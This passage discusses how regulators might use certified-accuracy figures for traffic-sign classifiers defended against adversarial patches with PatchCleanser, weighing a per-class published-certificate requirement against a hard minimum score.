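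The two positions mostly concern different uses of certificates, so they conflict less than they seem to. A design standard would apply to test images with known labels, where certified accuracy has a clear meaning. The warning applies mainly to certificates on images of unknown origin. A standard could require manufacturers to publish certified accuracy for each sign class, using patch sizes taken from a threat analysis, and to repeat the calculation after each update. This would serve the purpose of a design standard and avoid most of the problem that the warning describes.

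A minimum score would be harder to justify. PatchCleanser's masks can hide the digits that distinguish two speed limits, so a high minimum for every class could rule out using it to read speed limits unless road authorities changed the signs. A regulator could instead set a requirement for the vehicle's speed and let the manufacturer meet it with a map, a cautious fallback or a better classifier.
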